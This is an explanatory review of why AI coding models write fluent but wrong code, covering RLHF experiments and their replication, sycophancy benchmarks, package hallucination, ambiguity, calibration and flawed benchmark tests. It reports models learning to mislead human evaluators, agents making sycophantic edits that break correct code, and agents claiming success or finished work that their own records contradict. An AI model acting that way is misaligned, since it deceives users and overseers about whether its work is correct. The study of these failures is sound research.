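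People who rate coding models usually pick the answer they prefer, and in the Virginia Tech study those preferences followed readability much more closely than perceived correctness. A reward model trained on such choices would probably give lower scores to nested loops with no helper functions and higher scores to tidy code with a confident explanation. Training a coding model on those scores might produce wrong programs that are easier to read but fail the first test anyone tries, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues saw. This route to convincing wrong code seems at least as likely as the one they found, but their programming experiment didn't test it.

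### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues did test learned reward models, but on reading comprehension. A model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. One of the reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a general preference leaderboard. After training against it, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, a larger increase than in programming. This experiment is the closest in the paper to ordinary RLHF, but its results have held up worst.

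In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report faults they found in the experiment's code while trying to build on it. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. On most questions, the model being trained could only guess, and the reward model had no way to check whether the guess was right. In terms of the worked example, training could reinforce only plausible answers, because the model mostly had no means of finding correct ones.

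When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole story and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, the result reversed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward. When they cut the story again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to depend on details of the set-up. They repeated only one of the two reading experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the arguments for the remaining wrong answers may still have become more persuasive.

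Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, on the forum LessWrong. They pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, since raters often approve things they can't check. Still, a rushed reader can look up a sentence or two, and developers normally try to give a model enough information to answer the question.

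The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense code, which might account for some of the lost readability, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The control gives a reason to agree. A better reward raised correctness there, so if the control ran under the same limits, the model could still write correct programs within them.

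Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say such misleading behavior has already appeared in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback. They object to treating this experiment as a measure of how strong the effect is in standard RLHF. Neither experiment tested code with a learned reward model, since the one that trained a reward model on votes used a different task. The two groups also haven't tested programming with a larger model.

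### Approval training and HumanEval

In an earlier paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on human approval makes a coding model write more correct programs. They took models of several sizes that they had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub, gave them the same RLHF training as a general assistant, and compared their HumanEval scores before and after.

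RLHF lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the larger ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, improved at every value of k in pass@k. Bai and colleagues had worried that RLHF would make the model's output less varied and hurt its scores at large k, so they tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each version and compared the best results. RLHF still gave a modest improvement.

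A prompt improved the model's coding slightly more than RLHF did. Bai and colleagues gave the 52-billion-parameter model without RLHF some sample conversations with a helpful assistant, including a couple of coding examples. In the prompt, the assistant also said that it had tested the requested function and knew it was correct, before the model had written any of it. The result suggests that RLHF taught the model little new about programming and helped it use ability it already had, perhaps by making it better at following instructions.

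A model tends to write worse code when its prompt contains buggy code, because it continues in the style it is given. Bai and colleagues also tested their RLHF models on prompts like this, and the models did no better than they had before RLHF. Approval training hadn't taught them to write correct code when the code around it was wrong.

This is compatible with the idea that approval can favour convincing mistakes, because the raters had almost no code to approve. Bai and colleagues never asked them to test the model's coding and doubted that many of them could program. Any mistakes the raters would have made about code therefore could not have affected the reward. The study shows that a developer can train a large coding model to be agreeable in conversation without damaging its programming ability. It could not have detected whether raters' mistakes about code would spread through training.

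### Sycophancy in coding agents

A model can also give in to a user's mistaken feedback during a task. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Suppose an agent has written the corrected interval function, which returns [1,10] for the bookings [1,10] and [2,3], and the user complains that the short meeting has disappeared. The function is right because the user asked it to merge overlapping bookings, but a sycophantic agent will apologise and change it.

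In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard coding agents edited their source files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Some of these edits broke working code. An agent could make such an edit without saying that the critic was right, so a study of the replies alone would have missed part of the damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) introduces CAVE-BENCH, a benchmark that scores what an agent does to correct work after a false accusation and what state it leaves the files in.

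Telling an agent to stand firm against complaints works poorly, because many complaints are justified. In the *Thinking-in-Bets* experiments, agents told to do this left the code alone after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports about unfinished work. The study proposes that the agent write down what it has tested before it reads the user's reply. If a complaint contradicts a tested claim, the agent can ask for an input that fails. This method reduced the rate of edits after mistaken complaints to between 23% and 50%, and raised one model's task completion from 55% to 70%. The agent also attempted a fix after every valid report, though there were only 11.

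Experiments on pushback can make models look worse than they are if they leave out cases where the user is right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which covers language models in general, found that pushback led models to correct wrong answers more than to abandon right ones when replies were long enough for them to finish reasoning. In shorter replies, correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones went together, and suppressing one suppressed the other. Questioning a program may therefore help even when the user doesn't know where the bug is, provided the model has space to work through the code again.

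Users sometimes ask for more changes without making any complaint, right or wrong. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, using refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They gave 50 short, clean Java programs and 10 good student projects to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in the agents Codex and Claude Code. A simulated user then asked for further refactoring ten times in a row and never said what to change or why.

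Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round. After that, the measures of complexity and maintainability levelled off, while classes came to depend more on one another. The agents kept editing, leaving the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. In the most extreme case, an agent's edits added up to 31 times the size of the original code before it first stopped. Agents also resumed editing after declaring the work finished, and setting GPT-5.5 to reason longer didn't prevent this.

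Whether this counts as sycophancy is debatable. The simulated user, which Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues describe as deliberately demanding, asked for changes ten times, and an agent that refused the second request would annoy many people. The researchers also measured edits rather than failures, so their results don't show how often the agents broke anything. But each needless edit gives the next reviewer more to read, and an agent that never says the code is good enough doesn't help a beginner who can't judge that alone.

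An assistant's agreement may harm beginners most. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) asked novices to find deliberate errors in machine-learning code with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic version of the assistant was prompted to affirm the user's beliefs even when they were flawed, to supply whatever wrong method the user asked for and never to hint at a better one. The study concluded that such assistants mislead novices. Because the researchers prompted the sycophancy, the study is evidence about its effects but not about why models become sycophantic.

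Researchers usually blame sycophancy on preference training, which is reasonable because people like agreement and reward models learn to score it highly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on three open models, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. It uses three benchmarks, none involving code, which cover giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions and flattering the user in personal matters.

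After fine-tuning on examples, but before preference training, each model already had at least 92% of its final sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. The three models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, so a long run of RLHF against a reward model could still have a larger effect. Even so, Yang and colleagues' results make it hard to treat approval training as the main source of sycophancy in these models.

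Their results also give little reason to expect that checkable rewards will remove it. After preference training, Olmo 3 was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During that stage, it went from echoing users' opinions 81.8% of the time to 93.5%, and from giving up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions under pressure 63.8% of the time to 67.9%.

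## Why can a model write fluent code that computes the wrong thing?

A coding model would make plausible mistakes even if nobody had ever rated its answers. It learns from text, where a wrong line of code can look almost the same as the right one, and without tools it can't run the program it writes. Users also leave out details that the model has to guess. Newer models have improved at some of this, especially working out what a short program does. They still tend to guess at unclear requests instead of asking for clarification, and their stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a given program works.

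### Likely text and correct code

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty, which doesn't depend on how each token affects what the program computes.

The faulty and corrected `merge` functions are identical up to `merged[-1][1] =`, where the next token is `end` in the faulty version and `max` in the corrected one. Suppose the model gives `max` a probability of 0.5 and `end` a probability of 0.4. The penalty is then 0.69 if the training text has `max` and 0.92 if it has `end`. The rest of the corrected expression adds almost nothing to the penalty, because little else could follow `max(`. The corrected function is therefore only 1.25 times as likely as the faulty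 one, and a model that samples from these probabilities will write `end` 40% of the time.

A choice that doesn't affect the program's output can carry a larger penalty. If the model assigns a probability of 0.4 each to `merged` and `result` as the name of the list, the penalty for either name is 0.92. Training can then reduce the penalty more by improving the prediction of the name than by improving the prediction of `max`.

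A model is likely to write the wrong line partly because the same line is right in similar programs. To group the page numbers 3, 4, 5 and 9 into the ranges 3–5 and 9, a program goes through them in order and extends a range by setting its end to the new number. That works because each number is larger than the one before. The surrounding code looks much like the code in `merge`, but in `merge` a later booking can end before an earlier one.

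Likelihood does carry some information about correctness, since working code is presumably more common in the training data than any particular bug. That would explain why picking the most likely of Codex-S's programs worked better than picking one at random, though still much worse than using the tests to pick.

Comparing programs' correctness with their similarity to human solutions gives indirect support. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gave six models 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages. It tested each program and used CodeBLEU to measure its similarity to up to 250 correct human solutions, keeping the best match. CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU that gives most of its weight to program structure and data flow.

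Stronger models generally scored higher on both correctness and similarity to the human programs, and both scores dropped on harder problems. But the two best models had the same average similarity in C++ (0.65), while GPT-4.1-mini passed 68% of its test runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 57%. When Nogueira and colleagues told the models how their programs had failed and gave them two more tries, the pass rate at k=1 rose by five points on average and similarity hardly changed. The successful repairs were mostly small, such as adding a missing import, so a program can have nearly the whole text of a correct solution and still fail.

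### Fewer crashes, more wrong answers

The same experiment shows how the mix of errors changes as models improve. Qwen2.5 14B, a small general-purpose model, often failed in obvious ways. In Rust, a language with a strict compiler, 42% of its test runs failed because the program didn't compile, and only about a fifth of its failures were wrong output. For GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest model tested, wrong output accounted for 64% to 78% of failures, depending on the language. Both models are well behind the current frontier, so their scores are out of date, but once a model has learned to write valid code, its failures will mostly be programs that are valid but do the wrong thing.

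Feedback also helped least with these errors. It reduced compilation errors by four points on average, while the share of runs with wrong output rose by one, partly because some repaired programs now ran and gave wrong answers. This is unsurprising because the prompt included the compiler's message for a compilation error, but for a wrong answer it included only a notice that the program had failed the tests, without an input on which it failed.

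Nogueira and colleagues also read about 30 failures of each kind. The compilation errors had simple causes, such as a missing header or a variable used outside the part of the program that defines it. Some runtime errors depended on the language. When a calculation produced a number too large for its type, Rust stopped the program, while C, C++ and Java usually carried on with a wrong value. The wrong outputs had no dominant cause. Some programs ignored a constraint in the problem, some followed the wrong logic, and others missed an edge case.

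In one problem, two players take turns choosing dishes, each dish has a separate value for each player, and both try to finish as far ahead as possible. The model's program ranked the dishes by the first player's value minus the second's. A comment above the line accurately described this ranking, but the ranking was wrong. It should have added the two values, because taking a dish also keeps it from the opponent. If dish A is worth 10 to both players and dish B is worth 5 to the first player and 0 to the second, the program has the first player take B and lose by 5 points, when taking A would win by 10.

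Another program had to check whether √a + √b is less than √c. It computed the square roots and compared them, which works for ordinary inputs. It failed on a test with very large numbers and nearly equal sides, because the computer stores square roots with limited precision. A safe program avoids square roots by checking that c is greater than a + b and that 4ab is less than (c − a − b)². Most readers would accept the first version, which translates the question directly.

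### Predicting what a program will do

A programmer can find the bug in `merge` by working through the bookings [1,10] and [2,3] by hand. Researchers test whether models can do the same by giving them a program and an input and asking for the output without running the code. The best-known test is CRUXEval, from 2024, which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Its makers kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work through mentally, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports that three older models, each with about seven billion parameters, still scored below 50% on 200 of these functions, with DeepSeek-Coder at 45.5%, CodeLlama at 36.5% and Llama 2 at 17.5%.

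Current models do much better, so Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*. The test has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to contest problems. Each case has a short-running input and a longer-running one. In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counts at each character. The short string has five characters and the long one has 1,002.

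The models had to predict the final output for each input. For the longer one, they also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it ended. The table shows the share of completed answers that were correct.

| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
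| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes the largest difference. Tracing two passes through a loop is enough to expose the bug in `merge`, so the best models should do it easily if they try a case with one booking inside another. A model that completes a line in an editor usually has to answer too fast to reason, and the scores without reasoning suggest that it predicts poorly what the surrounding code will do.

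Longer runs remain difficult even with reasoning. On the Python programs, switching to the longer input turned 339 correct predictions into wrong ones and only 26 wrong ones into correct ones. Chen, Bucur and colleagues don't attribute this to length alone, because the longer inputs also lead to different branches and different numbers. The worst results came from one routine in NetworkX, a Python network library. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and every other setting answered none correctly. One routine is little evidence about library code in general, but it shows how far scores can fall outside contest problems.

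A model that gets better at tracing code doesn't necessarily get better at writing it. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model, in which developers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on records of how variables change as Python programs run. Its CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training on software tasks, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for an agent to fix, compared with 18.6% without the records. An agent on that benchmark can run the code, so it may have little need to predict the result.

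Predicting what a program will do could help a model check it before running it. A 2024 study found that models could not reliably predict what their own programs would do. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models can do this reliably after training on both problem solving and output prediction, though they predict less accurately than models trained on prediction alone. CODERL+ also builds execution into reinforcement learning training.

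### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, collections of code that other people publish in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can produce a package name that follows the usual conventions but doesn't belong to any package. This mistake is typical of a system that learned from text, because a made-up name may be as plausible as a real one.

An error like this is usually easy to notice because the installation fails. The exception is slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers the invented name and publishes a malicious package under it, so the installation succeeds.

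In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least at the frontier. Commercial models have barely improved, since the best in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, was already at 3.59%.

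These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Churilov first checked names against 2025 package lists and got rates about a quarter higher. Some of the names counted as invented were correct imports of packages registered under a different name, as when a program installs PyYAML but imports `yaml`. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, but the average would have been 32.3% if the study had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. Neither figure contradicts Churilov's, because the two studies tested different models.

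All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, 54 of which are one character away from the name of a real package. Tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name could explain some of the overlap, since model developers all train on much the same public text. Within six months, people had registered real packages under about 1% of all the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

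Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent that can search a registry should do better, though it could still install a malicious package if somebody has registered the name. A model that relies on memory can also misuse real packages whose functions have changed since its training data was collected. A call to a function that no longer exists fails immediately, while a changed default setting can alter the result without any error.

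### Requests that leave behaviour unstated

Sometimes the code correctly implements the model's interpretation of the request, but the user meant something else. For example, the request for `merge` didn't specify whether touching bookings overlap. The model wrote `<=` instead of `<`, which treats them as overlapping. Its explanation mentioned that the function handles touching intervals, but not that the request could be read either way.

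*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a request as ambiguous if it has two plausible readings that give different outputs on at least one input. "Remove duplicate occurrences" is ambiguous in this sense. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program drops every number that appears twice and returns 1, 3, 5. Another keeps the first copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

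To measure the effect, the researchers built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 clear programming tasks. They had models rewrite each task in four ways: with a word that has two meanings, an unclear grammatical reference, a phrase that has two meanings, or a missing detail. Experts checked 1,312 of the rewrites by hand. Every model tested did worse on the ambiguous versions, and GPT-4's score fell by more than 30%. When given the same task repeatedly, models often wrote programs that behaved differently.

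Part of the drop in scores comes from missing information that no programmer could work around. One original task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and the vague version asks only for the product of the digits. For 3526, the expected answer is 15, but a program that follows the vague version literally returns 180 and fails. The tests accept only the original meaning, so a model that sees the vague version can pass only by luck or by remembering the original task.

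A good programmer asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Yang, Hu and colleagues also asked models whether each request was ambiguous. The models identified most of the ambiguous requests but also flagged many clear ones, and they usually failed to pinpoint the ambiguity or explain how to resolve it. A coding assistant that asked for clarification whenever it flagged a request would therefore ask many unnecessary questions.

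ClarifyGPT compares several programs for the same request and asks the user about the request if the programs are inconsistent, according to *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025). For example, if one version of `merge` uses `<=` and another uses `<`, the first combines the bookings [1,4] and [4,6] into [1,6] and the second keeps them separate, so the user can say which result is right. Comparing programs can't help if they all make the same unstated choice. TiCoder, which the survey also describes, generates test cases for the user to confirm. A test that puts one booking inside another would also catch the missing `max`.

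*CONTRA* (2026) generates a broad set of clarifying questions and keeps only those whose answers would change what the program does, so it would drop a question about variable names. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) instead trains a classifier to detect unclear requests and a second model to write the question. *ClarEval* (2026) tests whether agents ask at all. It removes details from clear tasks and has a simulated user supply them only when the agent asks about them.

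In real projects, the missing information is often in the surrounding code or in what colleagues know. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), practitioners most often complained about having to rewrite, correct or revert AI-written code. The second most common complaint was code that overlooked the project's requirements or context, ahead of code that was incorrect or made up. Better tracing of programs would do little to fix the context problem, because a model can't follow a requirement it hasn't been given or looked for.

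### How well confidence predicts correctness

A model that makes these mistakes would be much easier to use if its confidence predicted when it was likely to make them. That confidence could come from the probabilities it assigns to tokens or from asking it how likely the code is to work. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its programs are correct, so that, for example, 80% of the programs it gives 80% confidence are correct.

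Take a model that writes 100 programs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 42 of those pass, which is 70%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 20 pass, which is 50%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and pass rate, weighted by the number of programs:

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.16

The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence in each program and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Here it is about 0.25, no better than a model would score by giving every program a confidence of 50%.

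Someone deciding which programs to check also needs the model's confidence scores to separate correct programs from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the example scores 0.60. If it reported 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its AUROC would stay at 0.60 because the ranking of the programs wouldn't change.

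Real models do somewhat better than that, but not reliably. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models stated their confidence in their answers to LiveCodeBench problems, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.79 and calibration errors from 0.06 to 0.26. At an AUROC of 0.59, a model's stated confidence would tell a user little about whether its answer was correct.

Rewarding only correct answers can leave a model badly overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on code with checkable rewards. After standard training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the average calibration error on four sets of problems was 0.315. With RLCR, which also rewards accurate confidence, the error was lower but still large, at 0.228, and the pass rate was almost the same (50.2%, compared with 49.5%).

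The error was also much larger on hard problems. After standard training, it was 0.086 on HumanEval+, where 85% of programs passed, and 0.396 on the newest LiveCodeBench set, where 34% passed. If all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 94% to 73% while the pass rate fell by 51 points.

Agreement between several attempts can predict whether code is correct better than the model's own estimate. *Functional Entropy* (2026) compares ways to predict correctness, using five models and 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Methods that checked whether several sampled programs behave the same way had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Such a check would catch the bug in `merge` if some samples used `max` and others didn't, but if nearly all of them left it out, the wrong program would look correct.

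Coding agents are overconfident too, even though they can run their code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success on software tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and all three overestimated their chances. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code, and another agent monitoring the work partway through put it at 78%.

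The feedback agents get may partly explain this. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business software. The software reported errors such as a wrong field name, so the agent could fix them, but it silently accepted decisions that broke company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. Agents can also make claims that contradict evidence they already have. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents to a user's requirements, and some delivered programs that read as complete but didn't work. They also reported finishing work that their own records showed they hadn't finished.

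## If code passes its tests, is it correct?

Passing its tests makes a program more likely to be correct, but it doesn't settle the matter. Besides accepting wrong programs (false positives), a test suite can check for something the request never mentioned, so that a correct program fails, which is a false negative. A benchmark score contains both kinds of error:

score = share of correct programs + false positives − false negatives

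Each term is a share of all the programs tested. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct. If 10 of the wrong programs pass the tests and 10 of the correct ones fail, the score is 60%. This matches the true share of correct programs, even though the tests gave the wrong result for 20 programs.

### More tests for HumanEval

Early benchmarks had few tests per problem, so some wrong programs were likely to pass. In 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark, and applied it to HumanEval's 164 problems. EvalPlus prompts ChatGPT with a problem's reference solution to get inputs that might expose mistakes. It then makes small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to a thousand more. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on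 every input and counts any difference in output as a failure. Some generated inputs make no sense for the problem, such as a negative number where the problem assumes a positive one, so the researchers wrote conditions for 83 of the problems to filter these out.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that had passed HumanEval's original tests were therefore wrong.

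The extra tests also changed the order of some models. On the original tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT, and Phind-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT by two points. Both beat ChatGPT on the new tests, scoring 64.6% and 67.1% respectively. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's lead over ChatGPT was only two problems, so the new order isn't certain either.

In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, but Python sets don't keep their elements in order. The program still passed the original tests because the numbers in their answers, such as 2, 3 and 4, happen to come out of a set in order. It failed when EvalPlus used the list [6,8,1] for both inputs.

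Adding tests helps only if they use the right inputs. Programmers often judge a test suite by its branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests run. When the researchers kept only enough tests to cover the same branches as the full suite, about 11 per problem, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they kept tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, about 14 per problem, its score fell to 78.7%, close to its score with all 764 tests. The faulty `merge` function shows why coverage is a weak guide. It passes a single test with the bookings [1,4] and [2,5], even though that test runs both of its branches.

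The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five missed edge cases and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because of missing brackets. None of the original tests included such a date. EvalPlus tests based on that solution would have failed correct programs, so the researchers rewrote all the reference solutions.

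### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on larger programs than HumanEval does. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project and the request and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check that the patch makes the requested change and that other features still work. Most of the tasks would take an engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI.

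In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the test results. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it into main means accepting it.) METR had four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for a sample of 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

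Maintainers can reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points below without the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for maintainers' strictness with human patches.

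Not all of those patches were wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

A patch that a maintainer rejects only for its quality may be functionally correct, so the 24.2 points don't estimate the share of wrong programs. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality problems in its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus did better mainly because patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than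 the Anthropic models.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' scores were still roughly half their automated scores, so small objections at the end of a review don't explain most of the gap.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better.

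The review also differed from normal work. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. They may have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had already accepted them. If recognising those patches raised the 68% baseline, the adjustment makes the gap look larger than it is. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so part of that difference may come from one person's standards.

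The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments matters a great deal when researchers convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when its code was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR also found that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this result was weaker when METR included only the leading model of each period.

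### Tests that fail correct code

METR looked mainly at patches that passed, so its study is informative about false positives. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, where false negatives are more likely. Of the 500 tasks, the audit covered 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

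The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the request didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for functionality it didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other problems. These flaws mostly lower scores, because a correct solution to the stated problem can fail.

In one task, an agent has to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it reads type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request never mentions. If an agent solves the problem with a function of a different name, the tests crash before they check its code. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that also fixed two other issues, so an agent that does only what the request says will fail.

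The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked as likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't pick may include more. The 16% is already above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The tests did much better in METR's small check of failing patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 of them, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because METR's patches came from three projects and weren't a random sample, while OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing. The maintainers also judged whether each patch was good enough to accept, which is a higher standard than functional correctness.

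A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the request didn't mention. The model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the project had introduced it. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got each to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Such a patch may well be correct, so it isn't necessarily a false positive, but it raises the score without showing that the model could solve a new problem.

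OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the project, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

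Some flaws in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, such as tests that are too strict or prompts that leave out a requirement or point toward the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little of the requested feature raise scores, because incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit by agents alone would have missed many possible false positives.

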